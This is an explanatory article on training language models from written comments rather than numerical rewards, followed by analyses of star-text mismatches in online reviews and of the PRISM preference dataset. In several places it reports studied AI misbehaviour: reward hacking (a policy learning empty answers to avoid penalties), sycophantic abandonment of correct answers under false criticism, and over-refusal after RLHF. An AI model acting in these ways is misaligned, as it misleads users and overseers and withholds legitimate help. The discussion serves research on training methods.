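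Long text adds difficulties that were absent from these experiments. A researcher can swap the colours of two cubes without changing their sizes, but making an answer more detailed usually makes it longer. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that swapping a quality such as toxicity between two texts may be hard. Labelling parts of an answer seems more practical, and Martín-Urcelay and colleagues suggest it as future work, with comments such as "the third paragraph is confusing". ReCouPLe would also need the same reason to recur across varied answers, as it did across tasks with different cube colours. "Too long" could recur thousands of times in a dataset, but a complaint about one wrong date might appear only once.

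## Feedback-conditional policies: training on comments without a numerical reward

In most of the methods so far, comments help train a reward model, and the policy still learns from a numerical reward. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* treats that reward as the bottleneck and trains the policy directly on the comments. The researchers call the result a feedback-conditional policy.

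They object to turning comments into numbers for three reasons. First, it loses information, as described earlier, since a correct but repetitive answer and a compact one full of typos can both get 0.8. Second, many comments, such as "I'm so happy" or "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", have no obvious value, so any number a developer assigns them is close to arbitrary. Third, rewards from different kinds of task have different scales, which can bias training on several at once. For example, praise is easier to earn on a simple maths problem than on a hard coding problem.

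The objection about scales is weaker against group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that most of this work competes with. GRPO compares an answer's reward only with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, so differences in difficulty between prompts don't matter much.

### Learning which answers earn which comments

Training has two stages. In the first, the starting model answers a set of prompts, and a person or another model comments on each answer. The policy then receives the comment together with the prompt and learns to produce the answer that earned it:

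$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, c, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $c$ is the comment and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer. The HelpSteer2 justification experiment instead trained the model to write the comment.

Bad answers are useful in this stage because the policy learns from them what kind of answer gets a bad comment. To get a good answer, a user or developer puts a favourable comment before the prompt, and the policy writes an answer that would fit it.

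The researchers give the example of asking for a Python function that flattens a list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. Suppose the starting model mostly writes either function A, which is correct but slow and long-winded, or function B, which is fast and compact but fails when lists are nested several levels deep. It seldom writes function C, which is correct, fast and compact. The training data would then contain many mixed comments and few purely favourable ones. The researchers hope that a language model can combine what it learned from the mixed comments, much as an image generator can draw a banana surfing after seeing pictures of bananas and of surfers.

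With enough data, the first stage approaches a policy given by Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y')}$$

The starting model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $p(c \mid x, y)$ is the probability that answer $y$ earns comment $c$. The formula takes how often the starting model writes each answer, multiplies it by how often that answer earns the comment, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With invented numbers for the comment "correct, efficient and compact":

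| Function | Starting probability | Chance of earning the comment | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct but slow | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 26% |
| B: fast but wrong on deep lists | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.009 | 23% |
| C: correct and fast | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.020 | 51% |

Function C's share of answers rises from 5% to 51%. Nobody knows the exact probability that a person will write a given comment, and a policy that writes one token at a time has to choose each token before the comment exists. Training avoids both problems because it needs only example pairs of answers and comments.

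In the second stage, the policy answers new prompts, each preceded by a favourable comment, and the commenter writes a fresh comment on each answer. Training then pairs the answer with the fresh comment rather than the favourable one. If the policy aims for "correct and clear" but makes a mistake, it learns that this answer goes with "incorrect". The researchers repeat this cycle many times. If learning were perfect and they always used the same favourable comment, one round would raise function C from 51% to 95%.

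### The number that remains

The researchers prove that this policy is also the solution to a familiar reward problem. For a favourable comment $c^+$, the policy in the formula is the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log p(c^+ \mid x, y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average log-probability of receiving the comment. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, penalizes moving away from the starting model, as in InstructGPT.

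In the example, functions A and B each have a reward of log 0.02, or −3.91, and function C has a reward of log 0.40, or −0.92. A policy that always wrote function C would have the highest reward, but a large penalty would reduce its total to −3.91. The starting model has no penalty and a total of −3.76. The mixture in the table has a total of −3.24, the highest possible.

So every answer still has a number, although no model has to output it. The target comment determines which answers get a high number. A policy conditioned on "correct and compact" has a different reward from one conditioned on "correct and well explained", so a developer can change the balance between qualities without training a new reward model. A vague comment makes a poor target because if "looks good" is equally likely for all three functions, the policy keeps writing them in the original proportions.

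Repeating the second stage also weakens the penalty. In the idealised case above, one round has the same effect as counting the reward twice, and each further round adds one to that count. The policy can therefore still drift towards answers that tend to earn the chosen comment, whether or not they are good.

If comments contain only a verdict on whether an answer is correct, and that verdict is always right, the formula keeps the correct answers in their original proportions and drops the rest. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone is meant to produce the same result. Any advantage of comments over correct-or-incorrect labels must therefore come from the other information they contain.

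### Results against training on scores

The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on mathematics problems and, separately, on general reasoning questions. They compared their method with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which trains only on correct answers, and with GRPO. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote all the comments and also gave the scores for GRPO. No people took part. The results are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks and three general ones:

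| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Correct answers only (RFT) | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Comments, first stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| Scores (GRPO) | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| RFT, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Comments, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

Training on comments worked about as well as training on scores, but not measurably better. Two of the five mathematics benchmarks are the 2024 and 2025 editions of a 30-problem competition, so solving one more problem in either would raise the five-benchmark average by about 0.7 points. Changing the number of prompts in each training round moved the comment-trained policy from 35.3% to 38.7%, a difference about ten times its lead over GRPO.

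The policy learned what the comments meant. When the researchers asked for answers that would earn pure praise, 22.7% contained code, compared with 74.3% when they asked for answers with "superfluous code". An ordinary chat version of the same model wrote no code in either case.

The scores GPT-5-nano gave also rose less for the comment-trained policy than for GRPO, though accuracy was similar. The researchers see this as a sign that their method avoids exploiting weaknesses in the scoring. That may be right, but GRPO's accuracy did not visibly suffer from its higher scores.

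The experiment also relied on numerical scores and correct answers more than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5-nano could see the right answer to each problem. The researchers dropped prompts where the model's answers were all right or all wrong, then used one right and one wrong answer for each remaining prompt. They also used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments were favourable enough to aim for. The training loss contains no reward, but a developer without reliable scores would need another way to select prompts, answers and comments.

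### Comments with the details removed

The comments in this experiment contained unusually little detail. GPT-5-nano was instructed to describe the answer and its reasoning in its summary using only adjectives and adverbs, and not to mention where the answer went wrong. A typical comment calls an answer correct, clear and logically sound. This is closer to a set of attribute ratings in words than to the complaint about the Romans. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn from verbal labels for several qualities, but it hardly tests whether the policy can use the details that distinguish comments from ratings.

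Critique fine-tuning, which trains the model to write the comments, can work well with detailed critiques, but with these bare comments it lowered accuracy from 27.0% to 9.1%. Putting the comment in the input keeps training from focusing on the comment's wording. That focus is likely a problem in HelpSteer2 too.

The researchers also had GPT-5-nano imitate ordinary users, writing comments such as "I'm satisfied with the final result." Accuracy was 32.8% with these comments and 35.3% with the reviewer-style ones under the same settings. This is encouraging for developers who have only casual remarks from users, although real users, unlike the simulated ones, don't have the answer key.

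Comments about length caused the most trouble. When the favourable comments included praise for being concise, the policy wrote shorter answers, which received more of this praise and led to even shorter answers. This made training unstable, so the researchers had to remove such comments from the targets. Reward models that favour long answers cause a similar problem in the opposite direction.

Evidence from real users is harder to interpret. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model revised answers with and without users' comments, and the revisions made without comments were judged better. The researchers attribute this to a problem with the evaluation, because the comments led to a larger share of changes in content rather than style. If they're right, a developer who tests comments with an automatic judge could wrongly conclude that they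 don't help.

### Keeping a reward model that writes

A developer can also keep the reward model and have it produce text instead of a score. Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, describe this as learning from "language feedback", but the language is the preferred answer, not a person's comment. Their reward model learns from ordinary pairwise comparisons to turn the rejected answer into the preferred one and to copy the preferred answer unchanged.

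To score a new answer, the reward model writes its own version, and a program compares the two:

1. Each token earns +1 for as long as the answer matches the reward model's version.
2. After the first difference, a token earns −1 if the reward model would have written something else at that point.
3. Later tokens that the reward model would also have written earn 0.

A policy therefore receives a reward for every token, but a good answer can earn hardly any positive rewards if it opens differently from the reward model's version.

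The researchers tested this with policies of 2 and 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4 as the judge. In a dialogue-summary dataset where 61% of the preferred summaries were the longer ones, ordinary RLHF made the 7B policy's summaries about 12% longer, while the new rewards hardly changed their length. On safety data, the policies refused too often after ordinary RLHF, and a separate helpfulness score for the 7B policy fell from −2.7 to −12.2. With the new rewards, the score fell only to −4.0, and the answers were also safer. Averaged over three tasks and both sizes, GPT-4 preferred the new policies to those trained with ordinary RLHF in 76.9% of comparisons.

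None of this required written comments, so a developer can get more detailed feedback from comparisons alone. The rewards can still go wrong. When Zhou and colleagues removed the positive points, the 7B policy learned to give empty answers 86% of the time, because an empty answer can't lose points.

Comments can also improve a conventional reward model during training. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a language model stands in for an expert, and its comments are used to update a cheaper reward model. This helped when the reward model was based on Qwen3-8B. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, adding the comments to its instructions generally worked no better than prompting it well without them.

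### Finding the words a comment refers to

A feedback-conditional policy learns from the whole answer and the whole comment, without any indication of which words the comment refers to. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, have the policy work this out itself. The policy first answers a prompt and receives feedback. It then goes through the same answer again with the feedback in view, and recalculates how likely it would be to write each token. The learning signal for a token is

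$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

where $f$ is the feedback. In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to $n$. The policy writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the policy gave the "+ 1" a probability of 0.9 before the feedback and 0.1 after it. The signal there is log(0.1/0.9), or −2.2, while tokens that the feedback doesn't affect get about zero. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same signal.

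On competitive programming problems, where the feedback was error messages and failed tests, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It also beat GRPO, 70.2% to 66.6%, on science and tool-use tasks with no written feedback, where the policy compared its failed attempts with its successful ones. Some of the gain in programming may therefore come from having a signal for every token rather than from the text of the feedback.

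*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also matches the phrases in a critique to the words they describe. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) keeps the usual reward and adds a second task, in which the policy predicts the comment its answer will receive.

### A judge's comments beside its score

Comments can also show a policy how to earn a higher score. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a model called DITTO to imitate people, such as a character from a novel or a student who makes a particular mistake. The policy writes a draft, and a judge, usually GPT-5-nano, gives it a score and a comment. The policy then sees the comment and writes a second version, which also gets a score. GRPO compares all the drafts and second versions for the same prompt and makes the higher-scoring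 ones more likely in response to the original prompt without the comment, so the finished policy needs no comments when people use it.

In one scenario, the policy plays a seller who needs at least $17.30 from a buyer who can't pay that much today. Early in training, it scores 1 on achieving its goal, and the judge comments that the seller never suggested a way for the buyer to reach the price. By step 100, the policy offers bonuses and credit and scores 3, and the judge comments that the seller needs a simpler deal. Each comment indicates what to try next, which the score alone doesn't.

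DITTO averaged 0.726 over ten tasks, compared with 0.678 for GRPO and 0.533 for the untrained model, and it beat GRPO on eight of the ten. GPT-5-nano judged many of the open-ended answers in both training and testing, which could favour a policy that had learned to write what it scores highly. That can't explain the gains of 11 to 14 points on three tasks with fixed correct answers. However, most tests had only about 100 questions, so the size of each gain is uncertain. DITTO also writes a second version of every draft, and some of its advantage may come from the extra attempts.

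A negotiation task in which characters have secrets to keep gave the clearest sign that the comments contained information the score lacked. The judge's comments could point out a leaked secret, but the overall score gave the policy little reason to avoid leaking one. GRPO became worse at keeping secrets during training, while DITTO largely didn't. On the same task, versions of Hübotter and colleagues' method without the GRPO reward collapsed on most measures, perhaps because comments about manners and tactics are harder to tie to particular words than error messages are.

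### When the comment is wrong

A policy that learns to follow comments may also follow bad ones. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the main risk of training on full comments, citing research on sycophancy in chatbots that give in to users. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) shows that the risk can be serious. When researchers told chemistry models that their answers were wrong, whether or not they were, the models gave up 22% to 32% of their correct answers, depending on the stage of training, but fixed only about 6% of their wrong ones. Accuracy fell most after training on preferences.

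Unlike these models, a feedback-conditional policy doesn't receive a comment on its answer when people use it, but it does follow the comment placed before the prompt. Asked for answers that would earn the comment "incoherent and incomplete", it solved 17.1% of problems on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 68.5% when the comment was favourable. The ordinary chat model solved about 77% either way. The researchers present this as evidence that the policy can be controlled, but it also means that anyone who can change the comment can make the policy's answers much worse.

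Wrong comments in the training data are a separate danger, and their effect depends on the kind of mistake. Random mistakes slow training but don't reverse it. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, and a careless commenter praises 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. By the formula above, aiming for praise raises the share of right answers to 56%, and one ideal round of the second stage raises it to 79%. But if commenters praise a fluent wrong answer 95% of the time and the right answer only 90%, every round shifts the policy towards the wrong one.

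The main experiment provides little evidence about either kind of mistake because GPT-5-nano had the correct answers. The researchers require only that comments not be deceptive, but a person can be honestly wrong about a proof or a medical claim.

DITTO has some protection against bad advice, because a second version that follows it should get a lower score, and training then makes that version less likely. But the same judge usually writes the comment and gives the score, so a judge who wrongly believes that a polite seller never names a price will make the same mistake in both. An independent score, such as one from a test that runs the code, could catch this kind of error.

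## Product and service reviews: stars that disagree with the text

Online reviews are the largest record of ratings that contradict their comments, because sites like Amazon and TripAdvisor have long asked customers for both a star rating and a written comment. Researchers' estimates of the share of contradictory reviews range from 3% to 30%. Much of that variation comes from differences in how they count, and some apparent contradictions occur only because software misreads the text.

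### Estimates from six sets of reviews

Most of these studies use a program called a classifier to label each review's text as positive or negative (and sometimes neutral), then compare the label with the stars. *A study on text-score disagreement in online reviews* (Fazzolari, Cozza and colleagues, 2017) did this for TripAdvisor hotel reviews, *Sentimento vs. Nota* (Moura Filho and de Sousa) for Portuguese-language reviews of apps on Google Play, and *Fault of Our Stars* (Abaiyan, Sutharsan and colleagues, 2026) for English-language reviews of tourist attractions in Sri Lanka.

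In *Fault in your stars*, Aralikatte, Gantayat and colleagues (2017) had three annotators read each app review without seeing its stars and give it the star rating they thought the text deserved. In *I grade what I get but write what I think*, Geierhos, Bäumer and colleagues (2015) studied two German sites where patients rate doctors in several categories. They compared each phrase about a category, such as the time taken for treatment, with the patient's rating for that category.

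*Why Aren't the Stars Aligned?* (Mudambi, Schuff and Zhang, 2014) found more disagreement between stars and text in Amazon reviews of products that are a matter of taste, such as books (41%), than in reviews of products that buyers can compare objectively, such as toasters (16%).

| Study | Reviews | What counts as disagreement | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mudambi and colleagues | 1,734 from Amazon | Stars and text misaligned | About 30% |
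| Aralikatte and colleagues | 8,600 from Google Play | Different classes (bad, neutral or good) | 20% |
| Abaiyan and colleagues | 16,156 of Sri Lankan attractions | Different classes (negative, neutral or positive) | 18.6% |
| Moura Filho and de Sousa | 10,000 from Google Play | Opposite classes, without three-star reviews | 17.7% |
| Fazzolari and colleagues | 164,300 from TripAdvisor | Opposite classes, without three-star reviews | 5.9% |
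| Geierhos and colleagues | 593,633 of German doctors | Phrase and category rating disagree | 3% to 12%, by category |

The definition of a mismatch can change the measured rate several times over. Aralikatte and colleagues treated one and two stars as bad, three as neutral, and four and five as good. One user loved Instagram but couldn't post videos and gave it five stars. Annotators gave the text three, so the review counts as a mismatch. If only opposite classes count (good against bad), as in the hotel study, their rate falls from 20% to 5.7%, and the Sri Lankan rate falls from 18.6% to 2.0%.

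The overall disagreement rate also depends on the mix of ratings. Moura Filho and de Sousa chose 2,500 reviews for each of one, two, four and five stars, an even split that doesn't reflect how people rate apps. Their classifier disagreed with 29% of the high ratings and 6% of the low ones. Excluding three-star reviews, two thirds of the ratings in Aralikatte and colleagues' sample are high. With that mix, the same disagreement rates for high and low ratings would give an overall rate of 21.5% instead of 17.7%.

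### How many mismatches are classifier errors?

The simplest classifiers look up words in a list of positive and negative terms. Zuhir, Salim and colleagues (2025) used one called VADER as a baseline in *Beyond Stars* and warn that it labels too many app reviews neutral and struggles with sarcasm and phrases like "not bad". Some complaints contain no negative words. Aralikatte and colleagues give the example "freezes after last update", which sounds harmless unless the reader knows it is about an app.

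Moura Filho and de Sousa looked for reviews whose stars disagree with the text, using a language model they had trained on tweets. The model agreed with human labels on 91% of 928 reviews. Because most reviews have no mismatch, even a small error rate produces many false mismatches.

Let $p$ be the true share of mismatches, $e$ the classifier's error rate and $q$ the share it flags. With only two classes, an error on a matching review creates a false mismatch and an error on a mismatched review hides a real one:

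$$q = p(1 - e) + (1 - p)e$$

Solving for the true share gives

$$p = \frac{q - e}{1 - 2e} = \frac{0.177 - 0.09}{1 - 0.18} \approx 0.106$$

The true mismatch rate would then be about 10.6%. Of the 1,772 reviews the classifier flagged, about 970 would be real mismatches and about 800 would be errors. It would also have missed about 100 real mismatches.

This calculation assumes that the human labels are correct and that the classifier is as accurate on the full set as on the sample. The four annotators agreed only moderately, and the researchers dropped 72 texts from the sample, most of them presumably because at least two annotators couldn't decide. The full set still contains such texts, so the classifier may be less accurate there. If its accuracy there were 88%, the estimate would fall to 7.5%.

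The calculation also assumes that the classifier errs equally often on matching and mismatched reviews. Without this assumption, the true rate could be as low as 8.7%, if every error created a false mismatch, or as high as 26.7%, if every error hid a real one.

The hand-labelled sample suggests that the classifier's errors are not independent. Of the 418 sample texts it labelled positive, 57 were negative. At that rate, about 530 of the 3,862 texts it labelled positive in the full set should be negative. But only 317 of the 3,862 had low stars, so at least 210 of the errors must be negative texts with high stars, which are real mismatches that the classifier missed. Even if all its other errors created false mismatches, the true mismatch rate would be about 14%, so 10.6% is probably too low, though the sample is small. A likely reason for the pattern is that mixed reviews are hard to classify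 and also more likely to have a score that doesn't fit their tone.

Fazzolari and colleagues' classifier was 97% accurate, so the same formula reduces their mismatch rate from 5.9% to 3.1%. But they measured that accuracy on Booking.com reviews with very high or very low scores, which are the easiest to classify. If the classifier was only 94% accurate on TripAdvisor reviews, its errors alone could produce all the mismatches they found.

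The Sri Lankan figure is even less certain. Abaiyan and colleagues' classifier was 83% accurate on 300 hand-labelled reviews, and one of the models they rejected reached 73%, apparently by giving every review the same label. With three classes, misclassifying a mismatched review may produce a different mismatch instead of hiding the mismatch. If half of such errors hide the mismatch, and errors are otherwise independent, the true mismatch rate is only about 2%. A sample of 300 can't rule out an accuracy of 87%, which would put the rate at about 7%. The researchers acknowledge that some of the mismatches may be classifier errors and that nobody checked them by hand.

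Aralikatte and colleagues also trained a classifier with 92% accuracy and checked by hand 760 reviews it had processed. By the formula, about a quarter of the 192 mismatches the classifier flagged should have been false, but the researchers judged only 18 (9%) to be false. They may have been inclined to agree with the classifier if they knew which reviews it had flagged. Still, together with the 20% from annotators who hadn't seen the stars, this is good evidence that many mismatches are real.

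### Warm words and three stars

Abaiyan and colleagues sorted their 3,005 mismatches into six patterns:

| Text | Stars | Name in the study | Share of mismatches | Share of all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3 | Conservative Rater | 38.4% | 7.1% |
| Neutral | 4–5 | Obligatory 5-Star | 28.3% | 5.3% |
| Negative | 3 | Frustrated Neutral | 16.9% | 3.1% |
| Negative | 4–5 | Polite Inflator | 7.3% | 1.4% |
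| Neutral | 1–2 | Harsh Deflator | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Positive | 1–2 | Punitive Rater | 3.7% | 0.7% |

The names describe motives that the researchers inferred rather than measured. The most common pattern, positive text with three stars, may come from people who save high ratings for exceptional places. It makes up 27.4% of mismatches among reviewers with at most five contributions to the site and 40.4% among those with more than 100, which fits the idea that standards rise with experience. If so, the rating and the text don't contradict each other, because three stars from a strict reviewer may mean the same as five from a generous one.

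The texts in the second pattern are neutral, though the pattern is easy to mistake for criticism with a top score. For example, it could include a review that only gives the opening hours and advises bringing water, which doesn't conflict with five stars. Openly negative text with four or five stars is much rarer, at 1.4% of all reviews.

Mismatches were most common for museums (26.3%) and least common for national parks (12.8%). Reviewers with more than 100 contributions were about twice as likely to write one as the least experienced group. Mismatched reviews were slightly longer, with a median of 296 characters against 279. The odds of a mismatch fell by about 5% with each year of travel, while the delay between the visit and the review made little difference.

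These associations are weak. Given one mismatched review and one matching one, the researchers' best model, which used all these factors, could pick out the mismatched one only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the associations may also come from the classifier's mistakes rather than the reviewers' behavior. The classifier was trained on tweets, so a long review that praises a museum's collection but complains about the ticket price would be harder for it than a short one about elephants.

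### Slips, old ratings and mixed experiences

Some mismatches are plain mistakes. One reviewer in Aralikatte and colleagues' data called Instagram the best in the world but gave it one star, perhaps because they thought that was the top rating.

Other mismatches arise because people write the text and choose the stars at different times. For example, a user might give an app five stars, then add a complaint when an update breaks it months later, without changing the rating. In a survey of about 90 app users, 65% said they never update their rating when they update their review. This would explain why the annotators found 414 negative texts with high stars but only 73 positive texts with low ones.

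In hotel reviews, mixed experiences seem to be the main cause of mismatches between stars and text. The classifier's labels conflicted with 17.3% of two-star ratings and 8.5% of four-star ratings, compared with 4.4% for one star and 3.0% for five. One guest was bitten by something in the bed and gave one star, but also praised the quiet area, the restaurants and the transport links, and the classifier labelled the review positive. The guest had decided that the bites outweighed everything else, and the rating reflects that decision better than a count of good and bad points does. Fazzolari and colleagues conclude that such mismatches indicate mixed opinions rather than inconsistency.

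Overall ratings can also be higher than ratings of specific aspects. In the restaurant reviews studied in *Boost Phrase-level Polarity Labelling with Review-level Sentiment Classification* (2015), overall ratings centre on four stars, while ratings of flavour, environment and service centre on two to three. An overall rating higher than all three cannot be a weighted average of them. The researchers think people are more honest about details, but diners may also value something the form didn't ask about, or use the two kinds of scale differently.

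Sometimes a review's stars and text are about different things. Some reviews of Quora, a question-and-answer app, discussed the questions and answers posted there instead of the app itself, which caused some of the classifier's false mismatches.

People may also soften a score to protect whoever receives it. *Reputation inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022), a study of an online marketplace where employers hire workers, argues that public ratings rise over time because raters don't want to harm the seller. According to Quartz's *good luck leaving your uber driver less than five stars*, about 15% of employers left clearly bad feedback in private, but only 4% gave a public rating of three stars or less. Employers were also more candid in written comments than in public scores. In March 2015, the platform began showing workers their private ratings in batches, and bad private feedback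 quickly became scarce. The work is unlikely to have improved so suddenly, which suggests that people adjust a score according to who will see it and what effect it will have.

### From customers to annotators

Reviewers choose what to review and write for other customers, while annotators of AI outputs write for a paying client who assigns the outputs and supplies guidelines. Annotators have less reason to be lenient out of kindness, because a low score for a chatbot's answer doesn't lose a service worker future jobs. But they may worry that the client will reject careless work, and so write a comment that fits the score they have already given. Their comments could then contradict their scores less often than reviewers' do, without being any more honest.

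Ratings also have less time to go out of date when an annotator gives the score and the comment in one sitting. HelpSteer3's annotators had to state their rating in the first sentence of the comment, which should make accidental mis-ratings easier to notice. Chatbot users who click a thumb and add a remark are more like reviewers because they choose when to give feedback, but their remarks go to the developer rather than to other customers.

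Mixed experiences carry over more directly. The reader of the wordy egg answer could praise its accuracy and still give it 2 out of 5. Differences in strictness probably carry over too. An annotator who has scored thousands of answers might give the top score less often, as experienced travellers seem to. Such differences would distort ratings more than comparisons, because a strict annotator and a generous one can still prefer the same answer.

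Classifier errors would also be a problem in reward model data, and a bigger one if contradictions are rare. Suppose 2% of comments on a chatbot's answers contradict their scores, and a developer searches for them with a classifier that is 95% accurate on both contradictory and consistent comments. It would flag 6.8% of the comments, and 72% of those flags would be false. The developer would need people to read a sample of the flagged comments before deciding how a reward model should treat the contradictions. They would also need to read a sample of the unflagged comments, because the Google Play classifier seems to have missed many real mismatches.

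## PRISM: scores, stated priorities and comments from the same people

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people what they wanted from an AI system, had them rate several answers to their own prompts, and then asked for comments. The dataset therefore records both what each person says they value in general and how the same person rated alternative answers. A hotel review has neither, because it contains only one guest's rating and comments on one stay.

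### What the participants did

The participants came from 75 countries and took part in late 2023. Most held six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on their values and two on a controversial topic. Up to four chatbots, drawn from a pool of 21, answered the first message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider. The chatbot with the highest rating then continued the conversation.

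| When | Feedback | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversations | Stated priorities, 0 to 100 | "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses" |
| After the first message | Overall rating of each answer, 1 to 100 | "Terrible" to "Perfect" |
| After the conversation | Attribute ratings of the favourite first answer | "The response was well-written" |
| After the conversation | Importance of each quality in that choice | "I chose this response because it was well-written" |
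| After the conversation | A comment on the whole conversation | What was good, bad or missing, and what would have been ideal |

The same seven qualities appear in the priorities, the attribute ratings and the reasons: factuality, helpfulness, fluency, safety, creativity, diversity of viewpoints, and fit with the participant's values. Length isn't among them. Kirk and colleagues told the chatbots to keep their answers to 50 words, partly so that length wouldn't sway the ratings, but the median answer had 57.

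Almost everyone said that helpfulness and factuality were important (averages of about 90 and 89), while fit with one's values averaged 54 and varied widely between people. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between these stated priorities and what the same people said about particular answers. People may not know what they want, or the two sets of questions may measure different things. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, a working paper by Chen and colleagues, uses PRISM to investigate which explanation is right.

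### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 first answers that 1,396 of the participants had rated. They wrote programs to measure 12 features of each answer, seven of which were meant to match the qualities in the survey. For example, they measured factuality by counting numbers and capitalised words, and diversity by counting phrases such as "some people argue". The other five features were length, lists and headings, positive tone, praise for the user, and refusals or disclaimers such as "as an AI".

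They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the rating:

$$\text{rating} = b + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_{12} x_{12} + m + p + e$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_{12}$ are the amounts of the 12 features in an answer, $\beta_k$ is the weight of feature $k$, and $e$ is whatever the other terms don't explain.

The term $b$ is a baseline for each conversation, which limits the comparison to one person's ratings of answers to the same prompt. Suppose a strict participant rates two answers 30 and 50, and a generous one rates two answers 70 and 90. The baselines absorb the averages of 40 and 80, leaving the same 20-point gap for both. The terms $m$ and $p$ similarly adjust for the chatbot that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen, so a feature isn't credited merely because a popular chatbot's answers tend to have it.

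| Feature | Matching quality in the survey | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Freedom from defects, such as a cut-off ending | Fluency | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases | Safety | +0.05 |

Length had the largest weight, though the survey had no question about it. The estimate is precise, with a standard error of 0.31, but length accounts for only a modest part of the differences in ratings. The typical gap between a participant's highest and lowest rating in a conversation was 52 points. Chatbot and screen position explained 19.5% of the variation, and adding all 12 features raised that only to 25.6%.

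After the first message, participants chose between two answers from the same chatbot, and longer answers still got higher ratings (+1.84 points). So the weight on length doesn't come only from better chatbots writing more. But nobody varied length on purpose, so some of this weight may come from the extra content in longer answers.

### Priorities and the qualities people see

If people act on their stated priorities, someone who cares more about factuality should give more weight to signs of it. Chen and colleagues tested this by letting each weight vary from person to person:

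$$\beta_k + \gamma_k S_{ik}$$

$S_{ik}$ is how far participant $i$'s priority for quality $k$ is above their own average priority. The analysis leaves out the 33 people who gave the same answer for all seven qualities, because their answers show no relative priorities. A positive $\gamma_k$ means that people who give quality $k$ a higher relative priority reward it more.

For the text measures, the average $\gamma$ across the seven qualities was 0.09 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25. Stated priorities were therefore almost no help in predicting which texts a person would rate highly. Helpfulness was the one partial exception, since people who rated it as more important gave somewhat more weight to similarity to the prompt.

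The researchers then replaced the text measures with other participants' ratings. They averaged each chatbot's attribute ratings from half of the participants, then tested whether these averages predicted the other half's overall ratings. The average $\gamma$ was now 0.85 points (standard error 0.23). People who gave helpfulness a high priority did tend to prefer chatbots that other participants had found helpful.

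This could happen if people with strong priorities simply preferred good chatbots, so Chen and colleagues also paired each priority with a quality that didn't match it, such as safety with a reputation for creativity. The average $\gamma$ fell to −0.06 for these pairs. After they removed each chatbot's general reputation, $\gamma$ for the matching pairs was still 0.29.

Much of the apparent gap between what people say and what they reward therefore comes from the measures. Only two of the seven text measures were clearly related to participants' perception of the quality they were meant to capture. The count of numbers and capitalised words, for instance, hardly predicted whether people found an answer factual. The averages also contain less noise than a feature of one answer, because they pool many people's opinions. Chen and colleagues accept that this may account for part of the difference.

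The lens model, which builds on the work of Egon Brunswik, is a standard way for psychologists to describe the problem. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* applies it to nurses, who judge a patient's risk from cues in clinical information. The model includes the correlations between each cue and the true risk, between each cue and the nurse's judgement, and between the judgement and the true risk. A nurse can rely heavily on a cue that has little to do with the risk.

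Readers of chatbot answers are in a similar position, because they usually can't tell whether an answer is factual without looking it up. In PRISM, length was the feature most strongly associated with perceived factuality. A participant who sincerely says they care only about facts might therefore score longer answers higher, taking length as a sign of factuality. PRISM doesn't record whether the answers were correct, so it can't show how reliable that sign was.

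### Requests for shorter answers

Participants did bring up length in their own words. Their comments had a median of 25 words, and Chen and colleagues wrote rules to find requests in them for shorter answers ("too wordy", "should be more concise") and for longer ones ("too vague", "needs more detail"). The rules found at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and at least one for longer answers from 24%.

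They gave each participant a score equal to the share of conversations with a request for shorter answers minus the share with a request for longer ones. Someone who asked for shorter answers in two of four conversations and never for longer ones scores 0.5. They then tested whether this score predicted the weight the participant gave to length in a different conversation.

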